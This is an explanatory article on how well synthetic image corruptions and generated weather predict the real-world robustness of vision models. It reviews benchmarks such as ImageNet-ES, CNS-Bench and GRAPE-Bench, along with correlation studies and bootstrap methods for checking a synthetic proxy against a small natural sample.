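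A computer controlled the shooting, and the pauses between settings alone add up to about two and a half days. Software cropped each photograph to the displayed picture. Three people then reviewed 2,000 sheets, each showing all the photographs of one original side by side, instead of checking 202,000 images separately.

The table shows accuracy on the test pictures for five of the models:

| Model | Originals | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
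|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 86.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Automatic exposure lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 54 points, to below its average across all the manual settings. Baek and colleagues attribute this to camera makers tuning automatic exposure for human viewers. Filming a bright screen in a dark room may also have skewed the camera's light meter reading, in which case the losses would be smaller in ordinary use. The last column is an upper limit, because the team chose the best setting after seeing the test results.

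EfficientNet-B3 is 1.9 points more accurate than SwinV2-B on the automatic-exposure photographs, although it is almost 4 points less accurate on the originals. This lead is uncertain because the 10,000 photographs show only 1,000 different pictures, and a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 points at 60% accuracy.

In a fine-tuning experiment, adding AugMix and DeepAugment to a ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Replacing half the training images with studio photographs, without these digital alterations, raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8% and on ImageNet-C by almost a point. However, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment on a larger dataset scored 61.4% over all manual settings, 11 points more than an ordinary ResNet-50, so more data may help where augmentation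 alone does not.

The class labels transfer automatically, but some settings leave almost nothing visible. ResNet-50's accuracy was about 5% on its worst settings. The average over all manual settings therefore depends on how many extreme combinations the team included.

A screen also cannot reproduce several natural effects. Baek and colleagues note that it emits light, which most real objects don't, and that it does not capture how light falls on solid objects. Lamps in the room cannot make a displayed cup cast a shadow or add a highlight to it. Everything on the screen is at nearly the same distance from the camera, so changing the aperture cannot blur the background while keeping the subject sharp. A slow shutter cannot add motion blur to a displayed dog because the image is still. Fog in the room would cover the displayed horizon and foreground equally.

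Printed pictures remove one of these limits. They reflect the light in the room, so changes in lighting affect them more, though they are still flat and motionless. For ImageNet-ES Diverse, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, took 192,000 photographs of 1,000 printed images under six lighting arrangements.

### Gradual weather from an image generator

Generators can produce effects that are difficult to calculate, such as snow settling on a fox. *CNS-Bench* used Stable Diffusion 2.0, which turns a text description into a picture by removing noise step by step. The process had four stages:

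1. Teach the generator a new "word" for each of 100 ImageNet classes, so that its pictures resemble ImageNet's. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the generated pictures from 68% to 74%, before any shift.
2. For each class and each of 14 shifts, train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that captures the difference between, say, "fox" and "fox in heavy snow". This took 1,400 adapters.
3. Generate each picture at six strengths from 0 to 2.5 by multiplying the adapter's weights by that number. The starting noise is the same each time, and the adapter is off for the first quarter of the steps, which fix the layout.
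4. Discard pictures that no longer show the labelled object.

Six of the shifts are weather or airborne dust: snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. The other eight are styles, such as cartoons and tattoos, so the benchmark's overall average is weak evidence of performance on naturally corrupted images.

Training the adapters took about 2,000 GPU hours, and generating 420,000 images took another 350. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, the total cost was $4,700. The published set contains 192,168 of those images (46%), so each one cost about 2.4 cents, compared with 48 cents for each photograph kept in ObjectNet.

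The discarded pictures point to a conflict in the method. In the table, the middle column comes from a survey of pictures in the finished benchmark, and the last from hand-checked pictures of snow and cartoon shifts before filtering:

| Strength | Shift clearly visible | Labelled object clearly present |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 92% |
| 2.0 | 76% | 84% |
| 2.5 | 84% | 71% |

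When the shift is strong enough to see, the object often starts to disappear, so the most useful pictures need the most checking.

The filter uses four checks: two measure how well a picture matches a text description of its class, and two measure how closely it resembles the unshifted version. The filter discards any picture that fails at least two. To test it, 14 graduate students labelled about 2,700 difficult pictures, with two students for each. The filter removed 88% of the pictures that had lost their object and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. An earlier method, which used only text matching, removed 90% but wrongly discarded 36% of the good ones. Many of those were difficult pictures, and losing them made a ResNet-50 look more robust than it was.

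In a final survey of 300 pictures, people found three that did not show the labelled class. The true rate could be from about 0.2% to 3%, which matters because the models' average accuracy drops are only 1 to 6 points.

The filter may also favour some of the models under test, because it relies on CLIP and DINOv2 and the benchmark ranks versions of both. The filter is more likely to remove pictures in which CLIP cannot recognise the object. Three versions of CLIP have the lowest relative corruption errors among the more than 40 classifiers tested. These scores may reflect real robustness, but an evaluator could check by filtering with a model that is not in the comparison.

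Increasing the strength of a shift gradually shows where a model begins to fail. Failures build up slowly in snow, but many models fail suddenly at strength 1.5 of the cartoon shift, perhaps because ImageNet has a class called "comic book". Rankings also change with strength. On the painting shift, a standard vision transformer (ViT) does better than the other designs at low strengths and worse at high ones. *CNS-Bench* reports ranking changes on other shifts too, but it treats two models as different if their one-sigma intervals do not overlap. This test is lenient, because it can find a difference between equally good models by chance up to one time in six.

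The team also compared the generated weather with 500 real photographs from the OOD-CV dataset. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 70% of the real snow photographs, 66% of the rain and 63% of the fog. Its accuracy on generated weather stayed at about 95% up to strength 1.5, and was still higher than on the real photographs at greater strengths. The team suspects that the real photographs are harder for reasons other than the weather, such as low quality and partly hidden objects. The generated weather could also be too easy. The fog result is too imprecise to show which explanation is right, because it comes from 24 photographs and has a margin of error of 19 points.

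### AI editing and driving simulators in 2026

Editing a labelled photograph should preserve more of its labels than generating a new picture. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compared two libraries of conventional filters with four AI editors for adding fog, rain, snow or night to 40 clear-day driving photographs from ACDC. Three AI models judged whether each result looked convincing and left the scene otherwise unchanged.

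The judges accepted 94.8% of the results from the best editor, Alibaba's Qwen, and 26.3% from the best filter library. The gap was much smaller for fog, where both libraries scored above 60%, but one library scored only 3% for snow.

For the better library, 97.5% of rejections were solely for an unrealistic appearance. By contrast, two-thirds of rejections for Qwen and 74% for OpenAI's editor were solely for changes to the scene. These rejections made up about 3% of all judgements on Qwen's pictures and 10% on OpenAI's.

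No people checked these judgements, and the judges often disagreed. Gemini accepted 44% of the altered pictures, while the other two accepted more than 70%. Gemini also accepted 99% of the real bad-weather photographs, so it may have detected artefacts that the others missed. Ruck and colleagues trust the ranking of methods more than the scores. They also warn that editors may exaggerate the weather, which would make a picture look convincing but test the wrong severity.

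Developers now apply the same idea to video. *RealWeather* (2026) changes the weather in real driving videos while trying to keep the scene the same. Almost no matching clear and bad-weather videos of the same drive exist, so the project made pairs by turning real bad-weather footage into artificial clear footage.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *AutoAWG* that existing methods struggle to produce good-looking weather while keeping the labels reusable. Their system strongly changes the overall appearance of a scene but is designed to preserve safety-critical objects. This protects the labels but could make the test too easy if cars and pedestrians are clearer than they would be in real fog.

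Companies also generate whole scenes. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that produces matching camera and lidar (laser-scanner) data for rare events such as a tornado, a flooded street or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, intended to provide a more rigorous safety benchmark. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that GAIA-3, a similar system from the British company Wayve, can vary visual conditions for robustness tests. Wayve says that its simulated tests closely match real driving results and that it now rejects a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. Checking the tests to decide which to reject adds to their cost.

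### How the labelling cost returns

Conventional software records what it covers in an image, so labels that are no longer correct can be fixed. Hasan and Peng could therefore delete the labels of hidden heads in their crowd pictures. An AI editor leaves no such record, so if it replaces a distant cyclist with a bush, the old label remains and a model that correctly detects no cyclist is marked wrong.

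Checking edited photographs for these changes can take more work than labelling new ones when the labels are simple classes. For *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), which tests whether models notice that an object lacks an essential part, three people each checked 452 photographs and an edited copy of every one, making 2,712 judgements in total. They sent 21 items back for re-editing at least once. The same procedure would take about 12,100 judgements for a set of 2,017 images, twice the roughly 6,050 needed for three workers to label 2,017 new photographs, as for VizWiz-Classification. Editing would still avoid the search for photographs taken in bad weather.

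Reusing labels saves more time for detailed street scenes. At ACDC's 3.3 hours per image, labelling 2,017 foggy photographs from scratch takes almost 6,700 hours. Suppose a checker needs five minutes to compare each edited picture with its labelled original, and 5% of the pictures need complete relabelling. Checking would take about 170 hours and relabelling about 330, for a total of about 500 hours, or 7% of the time needed to label every picture from scratch. Some projects do not reuse labels. Zhi and colleagues, for example, labelled the generated images in their drone study by hand.

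Discarding altered pictures is quicker than relabelling them, but it tends to remove small and distant objects, which fog affects most. An evaluator with detailed labels is probably better off using the depth formula for daytime fog, because it leaves every object in place. AI editing is more useful for snow and night, where conventional filters rarely look real, and for tests that need only one class label per picture.

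## Whether synthetic scores predict natural ones

Two papers on image classification reached opposite conclusions about whether synthetic scores predict natural ones. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic corruptions poorly predicted robustness on natural images. A year later, *The Many Faces of Robustness* called ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". More recent studies of street scenes and driving videos compare synthetic weather with real weather directly. Their results vary with the type of weather and how the researchers scored the models.

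### A weak link across 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 pretrained ImageNet models in 213 settings. The 78 standard models supplied the baseline for effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted images beyond what accuracy on standard test images predicts. Most of the others either used a technique meant to improve robustness (86 models) or were trained on much more data (30 models).

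For each non-standard model, the team calculated effective robustness on the synthetic corruptions and on each natural set. The correlation between effective robustness on the corruptions and on ImageNet-V2 was 0.24, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.40 given about 120 models. If both scores follow bell curves, two tests with correlation r rank a random pair of models in the same order with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. At 0.24 that probability is 58%, compared with 50% by chance.

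The average over all corruptions hides large differences between them:

| Synthetic corruption | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid frames | YouTube frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Motion blur | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
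| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 |

The last two columns are for still frames from video collections, where the correlations are much stronger. Video frames often have slight motion blur and compression damage, which may be why the synthetic blurs predict those scores well, though Taori and colleagues do not settle on a cause. The individual values need some caution because the full grid compares more than 40 synthetic tests with seven natural ones, so some of the highest will be due to chance. The values also depend on the software. The correlation between defocus blur and ObjectNet is 0.39 with the released ImageNet-C files, but −0.04 when the team's own code applies the blur.

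Training on a synthetic corruption can greatly improve a model's score on that corruption with little benefit on natural images, even when synthetic and natural scores correlate well. One network in the study was trained on images with altered colour saturation. When the test images had altered saturation, it lost 1 point of accuracy, while an ordinary network lost 12. On video, where accuracy is measured on the worst of several neighbouring frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

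Effective robustness also varies little between models on ImageNet-V2. Almost all the models scored between −1.4 and +2.1 points, whereas a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix reached 14.2 points on ImageNet-C. When true differences are this small, sampling noise makes up more of the measured differences and lowers the correlation. But noise is unlikely to explain the low correlation, because even if it made up a third of the variation on ImageNet-V2, the true correlation would be only about 0.29.

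### A stronger link on 1,000 blurred photographs

The natural sets above mostly test new scenes and viewpoints. *The Many Faces of Robustness* tests a real corruption, blur. Its Real Blurry Images dataset contains 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, found by searching Flickr for the class names together with the word "blurry". The paper compares errors on these photographs with average errors on ImageNet-C's four blurs.

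Nine of the ten models were versions of ResNet-50, and the tenth was the larger ResNet-152. In the table, pretraining means earlier training on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million labelled images. Self-attention is an added component that relates distant parts of a picture. Adversarial training trains the network on pictures with tiny changes calculated to fool it.

| Change to ResNet-50 | Error, synthetic blur | Error, real blur | Gain, synthetic | Gain, real |
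|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 58.7% | – | – |
| Self-attention | 62% | 56.5% | 3 points | 2.2 points |
| Speckle noise in training | 62% | 56.9% | 3 points | 1.8 points |
| Stylized training images | 61% | 56.7% | 4 points | 2.0 points |
| Pretraining | 59% | 54.8% | 6 points | 3.9 points |
| Larger network | 58% | 54.3% | 7 points | 4.4 points |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 10 points | 4.5 points |
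| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 11 points | 4.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 20 points | 7.0 points |
| Adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% | −9 points | −12.9 points |

Everything that helped on synthetic blur also helped on real blur, and adversarial training hurt on both. The errors on synthetic and real blur have a Pearson correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94.

Each error rate on the 1,000 real photographs has a margin of error of about 3 points. If only one of two models is right on 15% of the photographs, the difference in their error rates has a margin of about 2.4 points. The gains from self-attention, speckle noise and stylized images are all smaller than that. All the gains are also measured against a single ordinary ResNet-50. If that network happened to do badly on these photographs, every change would look better than it is.

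The direction of the gains carries over to real blur better than their size. DeepAugment with AugMix removes 20 points of error on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur. The methods that alter training pictures most keep 35% to 45% of their gain, whereas pretraining and the larger network keep almost two-thirds. Some of the progress on synthetic blur is probably specific to how the software blurs pictures, which fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentation helps most on corruptions that resemble the augmentation. This matters when choosing a model, because AugMix beats the larger network by 4 points on synthetic blur but only matches it on real blur.

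The paper's conclusion about ImageNet-C also goes well beyond blur, the only real corruption in the comparison. Good agreement on blur is no evidence that scores on the benchmark's synthetic fog or frost predict scores on real fog or frost. The blur in pictures that people have shared online and described as blurry may also differ from the accidental blur in security camera images.

### How both results can hold

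Some of the same networks appear in both papers, including the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Taori and colleagues found that it had no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet, despite its 14.2 points on ImageNet-C. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, it was the best of the ten models on real blur. These results don't conflict, because Recht and colleagues rejected blurred pictures when they built ImageNet-V2, so a network that is more accurate on blurred images has little chance to benefit there.

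*The Many Faces of Robustness* reports similar failures on photographs of shop fronts. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an error rate of 27.2% on those from North America and 56.7% on those from France. AugMix reduces the error in France only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raises it to 59.1%. The French photographs show different buildings but are not lower in quality, and neither paper gives any reason to expect synthetic corruptions to predict performance on them.

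The papers also score robustness differently. Taori and colleagues adjust for ordinary accuracy, while *The Many Faces of Robustness* compares raw error rates. The adjustment can greatly change a correlation, because a generally better model tends to do better on every test. If synthetic and natural scores each correlate at 0.87 with ordinary accuracy and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate with each other at 0.87 × 0.87, or 0.76.

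Adjusting for ordinary accuracy may greatly change how strongly synthetic and natural scores correlate. Gu and colleagues (2019) reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on pictures with altered colours and robustness across video frames. Taori and colleagues adjusted for ordinary accuracy and found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. They think the adjustment explains part of the difference, but people had also removed wrong labels and very blurry subjects from their videos. The correlations of around 0.7 that Laugros and colleagues found have a similar weakness, because they compare accuracy drops without adjusting for ordinary accuracy.

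However, accuracy on ordinary pictures cannot explain the result on real blur. All the models in that comparison except the adversarially trained network have error rates between 21.7% and 25.4% on ordinary pictures. The model that does best on real blur makes slightly more errors on ordinary pictures than the plain ResNet-50 (24.2% against 23.9%). This is good evidence that its advantage on synthetic blur reflects a real ability to handle blur.

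The correlation between synthetic and natural scores also depends on which models are included. Taori and colleagues also tested models on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions. Across all non-standard models, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of 0.35 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. With the same test sets and score, the correlation rose to 0.76 when they kept only models with robustness interventions other than adversarial training or extra data. Models trained on a billion Instagram pictures, for example, may have seen many paintings and cartoons, which would help on ImageNet-R but much less on noise or blur.

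An evaluator needs a correlation between synthetic and natural scores measured on models similar to those being compared. Evidence from ten versions of ResNet-50 is useful for choosing between training methods for a single network, but it is weaker support for ranking commercial models that differ in size, design and training data.

### Real fog, snow and darkness

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared synthetic corruptions with real ones for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. They took networks trained on Cityscapes, in 26 combinations of design and size, and tested them on Cityscapes validation images with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions applied at severity 3, and on ACDC's photographs of real fog, rain, snow and night.

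Their main score was mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the area where the prediction and the label overlap by the total area that either one covers, and the result is averaged over the classes. The last two columns below follow from the published correlations and the number of networks:

| Synthetic | Real | Correlation | 95% interval | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
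| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

The true intervals are wider, because many of the networks are different sizes of the same design. The difference between snow and fog is still too large for chance to explain easily.

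At the overall correlation of 0.759, about one pair of networks in four ranks in opposite orders on the synthetic and real tests. That may be acceptable for narrowing 20 candidates to five, but not for choosing the one that goes into a car. The results therefore don't support the conclusion Agnihotri and colleagues draw from this correlation, that "we do not need to go into the wild" to photograph bad conditions.

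The scores are also not adjusted for how well each network does in clear weather. The networks range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), and newer designs should do better in any weather. If scores on clear Cityscapes images had a correlation of 0.87 with both the synthetic and the real scores, general quality alone would produce the whole 0.759. If those correlations were 0.6 instead, a correlation of about 0.62 would remain after the adjustment. Without it, nobody can tell which case applies.

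For someone who only wants the best network in bad weather, raw scores are the right ones to predict. But a synthetic test is then useful only if it works better than picking the network with the best score on clear images, which requires no synthetic images. A correlation of 0.759 is impressive only if scores on clear images correlate less strongly with scores in bad weather.

The individual conditions raise further doubts. ImageNet-C's fog does not thicken with distance, so its poor match with real fog is not surprising. Synthetic frost seems to predict performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does, although the two intervals overlap and the order could be chance. Even so, an evaluator can't choose a proxy by its name. Brightness is an even worse match for night because it makes pictures lighter. Its low correlation is a reason to add synthetic darkness to the benchmark, rather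 than evidence that darkness cannot be simulated. None of the 15 corruptions is rain, so ACDC's rainy pictures have no direct counterpart.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested only severity 3 because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong for this kind of task. They acknowledge that other severities would be worth testing. If severity-3 fog is much thinner or thicker than the fog in ACDC, a different severity might give a better or worse correlation.

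Each network's score on its worst corruption correlated slightly more strongly with its ACDC score than its mean score across corruptions did. With 26 networks, so small a difference means little, but it suggests that an evaluator who cares about the worst case can report that score without predicting ACDC results less accurately.

This study used ACDC's existing labelled photographs of real weather. Anyone testing a similar driving network can use the same photographs and has little need for a synthetic proxy. A proxy would save the most money for a new camera, a different task or an unusual place, but the correlation found on Swiss roads may not hold in those cases.

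### A high correlation with reversals inside it

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows the same comparison for models that answer questions about video. It contains 10,841 synthetic samples and 572 real driving videos. Each has three multiple-choice questions of increasing difficulty, such as whether the car stopped for a red light or how many vehicles were waiting on the left.

About 3,000 of the synthetic samples are driving videos with rain, snow, night or fog added by software. The rest are everyday scenes with eight other corruptions, such as a wet lens or camera shake. The real videos include 190 in rain, 153 at night, 109 in snow and 100 in fog. The team tested 23 open-weight models on both sets.

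Two models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4-31B and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-32B, change places in every kind of weather:

| Condition | Gemma, synthetic | Cosmos, synthetic | Gemma, real | Cosmos, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 70.8% | 65.2% | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Snow | 68.8% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 77.7% |
| Night | 74.7% | 67.9% | 73.2% | 80.2% |
| Fog | 73.1% | 66.1% | 82.0% | 87.3% |

Gemma leads by 3.4 to 7.0 points in synthetic weather but trails by 5.2 to 7.4 in real weather. Over all 1,716 real questions, it trails by 6.3 points. If exactly one model is right on a fifth of the questions, the margin of error on that difference is about 2 points, or somewhat more because each video has three questions, so chance probably doesn't explain the overall reversal. For snow or fog alone, the margin of error is about 5 points, only slightly smaller than the gap.

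The reversal is weaker evidence about the weather itself. The synthetic driving videos come from a collection of accident footage, while the real ones come from other driving datasets with different scenes. The questions also differ, since software generated those about the synthetic videos and people wrote or revised those about the real ones. Accordingly, He and colleagues describe the reversal as part of a broader distribution shift. Either real rain or ordinary driving without an accident might favour Cosmos.

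Differences in video input may also have contributed. Gemma got at most 32 frames spread over each clip, while Cosmos got about two frames a second, so Gemma gets more frames than Cosmos from clips shorter than 16 seconds and fewer from longer ones. Of the eight models limited to 32 frames, seven rank lower on the real videos than on the synthetic ones and none ranks higher. Of the 13 that got two frames a second, eight rank higher on the real videos and four rank lower. Most of these 13 belong to the Qwen family, so their training is another possible cause. Image size could matter too, since the InternVL models shrink each frame to 448 by 448 pixels and the real clips are at least 1,280 pixels wide. Running all the models on the same frames at the same resolution would help separate these explanations.

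Despite the reversals, the two sets rank the models similarly overall. The rank correlation between the 23 overall scores is 0.85, or 0.87 if the synthetic score includes only the driving videos. But 40 of the 253 pairs of models, about one in six, change order. Cosmos-Reason2-8B moves from 15th on the synthetic set to 7th on the real one, and Qwen3.5-2B moves from 19th to 11th. The correlation stays high because the models range from under 1 billion parameters to 125 billion, and both sets easily separate the weakest from the strongest. The synthetic scores are much less useful for choosing between two good models.

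He and colleagues also report how much accuracy each model loses when the synthetic corruption is added, and adding this loss back gives the model's accuracy on the same videos without corruption. These clean scores rank the models almost exactly as the corrupted scores do, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Their rank correlation with the real scores is 0.87, compared with 0.85 for the corrupted scores. For ranking these 23 models in real bad weather, asking questions about synthetically corrupted videos was therefore no better than asking the same questions about clean ones.

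The synthetic scores are also poor estimates of real accuracy. Gemma scores 1.5 points lower on the real set than on the synthetic one, while Qwen3.5-0.8B scores 9.7 points higher, so no single correction would fit both models.

### When developers train on the proxy

He et al. also used the synthetic videos for training. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 30,924 questions about corrupted videos and tested it on the real set, which they kept out of training. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 81.1%, averaged over three runs. It improved in all four conditions, by 5.5 points in rain, 4.5 at night, 4.1 in snow and 2.8 in fog.

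Synthetic videos can therefore be useful for training even if they rank models unreliably. But the gain may come from practice at answering this type of question rather than from the corruptions. On the two easier levels, most of the improvement came within the first 3,000 questions. Training another copy on the same questions with clean videos would show how much the synthetic weather contributed.

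More training on the synthetic set did not always help. The team varied the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, and the number of passes through the training questions:

| Learning rate | Passes | Accuracy on held-out synthetic videos | Accuracy on real videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.0003) | Half | 85.7% | 77.8% |
| High (0.0003) | Two | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| Low (0.00001) | Two | 87.3% | 81.8% |

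At the high learning rate, longer training raised synthetic accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered real accuracy by 2.8 points. He and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the synthetic conditions. Testing on held-out synthetic videos did not reveal this drop because they contained the same kinds of corruption and question as the training videos.

The last two models in the table differ by 0.1 points on synthetic videos and by 6.8 points on real ones. A developer who chose among the three by synthetic accuracy would pick the one that scores 75.0% on real videos, which is lower than the model's score before fine-tuning.

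## Checking a proxy against a small natural sample

Published correlations come from other people's models, cameras and tasks, so an evaluator who wants to rely on a synthetic test needs their own small, labelled sample of naturally corrupted images. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes classifiers deliberately trained to do well on generated images and badly on real ones, a failure that nobody could have detected from the synthetic scores. Among ordinary networks, error on generated images did roughly follow error on real ones, so the evaluator uses the sample to find out how far a particular proxy can be trusted.

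In October 2026, Zhi and colleagues published a procedure for synthetic drone images that works for other cameras too:

1. Write down the decision, such as which of four detectors goes on the drone, and whether it depends on the ranking of the models or on accurate scores.
2. Fix the models and every setting that could change their answers, such as the version, the prompt, the image size and the confidence threshold. Use the same settings on both sets, and change nothing after seeing a result.
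3. Choose one main metric, and decide how to score answers that the software cannot read. Zhi and colleagues count an unreadable answer as finding nothing and keep the image in the test.
4. Collect natural images from the conditions the system will face, without looking at any model's answers to them.
5. Run every model on both sets and save its answer to each image.
6. For each pair of models, calculate a confidence interval for the difference in score on each set.
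7. Compare the kinds of error that the models make on the two sets.
8. Limit the conclusion to the task, the conditions and the models in the check.

### Intervals from resampling

The bootstrap is the simplest way to do step 6. From a natural sample of 76 images, the software draws 76 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and about 28 do not appear at all. It recalculates every model's score on that draw and takes the difference between each pair of models. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of each pair's differences form its interval. The evaluator then repeats this for the synthetic set. The software reuses the models' saved answers, so no model has to run again.

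Each draw must use the same images for every model. Two models tend to fail on the same hard photographs, so the difference between their scores varies less than it would if each model had its own sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" gain in precision and gives the formula

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

where SE is the standard error and r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual images.

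If the images come in groups, such as frames from one flight, the software should resample whole flights rather than single images. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Zhi and colleagues resampled single images, although they took the source frames for their synthetic set from videos at three frames a second. If several frames came from the same video, their confidence intervals are too narrow.

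Small samples also make common confidence intervals unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, simulated 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 questions and found that intervals from both the bootstrap and the usual normal formula missed the true accuracy too often. If a model gets all 20 photographs right, for example, both methods give an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, one of the methods they recommend for a single accuracy, runs from 84% to 100%. With a few dozen images, an evaluator should distrust any bootstrap interval that barely excludes zero.

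### Preserved, reversed and unresolved pairs

Zhi and colleagues sort each pair of models into one of three outcomes. The intervals here are invented, and positive numbers mean that model A is better:

| Outcome | A − B on natural images | A − B on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | +2 to +9 points | +4 to +7 points |
| Reversed | +2 to +9 points | −6 to −3 points |
| Unresolved | −1 to +7 points | +4 to +7 points |

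A pair is preserved if both intervals exclude zero and favour the same model. It is reversed if both exclude zero but favour different models. If either interval includes zero, the pair is unresolved.

The number of preserved pairs and the closeness of their models matter more than the absence of reversals, because an unresolved pair does not count as a pass. With a natural sample of ten images, almost every pair would be unresolved, and the evaluator could truthfully report that the proxy had produced no reversals.

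### Road debris: the same winner with different errors

In the first of their two cases, Zhi and colleagues tested four systems that follow a written instruction to find debris on roads. The real set has 76 drone images with 417 labelled pieces of debris, and the synthetic set has 200 images with 1,101 pieces, so both average 5.5 pieces per image.

An image generator added the debris to frames from real drone videos. An AI model then rejected blurred, implausible or exaggerated results, and a person reviewed every remaining image. Annotators drew the boxes by hand, and a second person checked them. Using the generator, the team avoided searching for littered roads but still had to do all the labelling. The results apply only to screened images, and unscreened output from the same generator might do worse.

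The metric was F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of pieces found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of pieces missed. A perfect system scores 1.

| System | F1, real | F1, synthetic | Found per image, real / synthetic | False alarms per image, real / synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 3.39 / 3.36 | 0.26 / 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 2.62 / 2.32 | 1.55 / 2.66 |
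| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 2.05 / 1.97 | 0.38 / 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 2.25 / 2.37 | 1.91 / 10.24 |

Every system scores lower on the synthetic images, but the systems rank in the same order on both sets. With four systems, an unrelated test would produce the same order one time in 24, so the intervals are better evidence. Of the six pairs of systems, three are preserved, none is reversed and three are unresolved. Gemini is in all three preserved pairs, and it came first in all 10,000 bootstrap draws on both sets.

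Because the synthetic set is larger, the team also drew random samples of 76 from its 200 images, without replacement. Gemini came first in all 10,000 samples, but the full ranking matched the ranking on the real images in only 71% of them. The synthetic set is therefore useful for identifying the best of these four systems, but not reliable for identifying the second best.

Gemini had already scored best on the 76 real images, so the proxy is useful only for evaluating new systems. The evidence for that use is weaker, because Gemini leads each of the other systems by at least 0.20 on real images, and no pair with a smaller gap kept its order in the check. A fifth system that scored close to Gemini would need a new comparison on real images.

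Rex-Omni finds about as much debris in synthetic images as in real ones, but it raises five times as many false alarms in the synthetic images. A developer who used only the proxy to decide what to fix might have spent months on a fault that is much rarer in practice. Perhaps the generator leaves marks on the road that resemble debris, or adds small pieces that the annotators missed. Looking at a few dozen of the false alarms would probably show the cause.

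The choice of metric can also affect whether real and synthetic images rank the models in the same order. By share of debris found, Qwen beats Rex-Omni on real images, 48% to 41%, but trails on synthetic ones, 42% to 43%. The synthetic gap is too small to count as a reversal, but an evaluator who chose the metric after seeing the results could report that the order matched or that it changed.

### Traffic objects: a different winner

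The second case covers eight classes of road user, such as cars, vans and pedestrians. The real set is 1,610 images from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs, and the synthetic set has 446 images from a different generator. The main metric was average precision on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Detector | Real | Synthetic | Rank, real / synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 | 1 / 4 |
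| RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 | 2 / 1 |
| YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 | 3 / 2 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 | 4 / 3 |

This time every detector scores higher on the synthetic images, and the top-scoring detector changes. Three of the six pairs of detectors change order, and all three include Faster R-CNN.

Zhi and colleagues calculated no intervals for this case, so they do not classify these pairs as reversed. Faster R-CNN leads by only 1.3 to 2.2 points on real images, and if chance could explain those leads, the pairs would be unresolved. Faster R-CNN also ranks first on real images, and RF-DETR first on synthetic ones, on the study's three secondary measures. This makes the disagreement more convincing, though all four measures use the same images, so chance in which images were sampled could affect them all.

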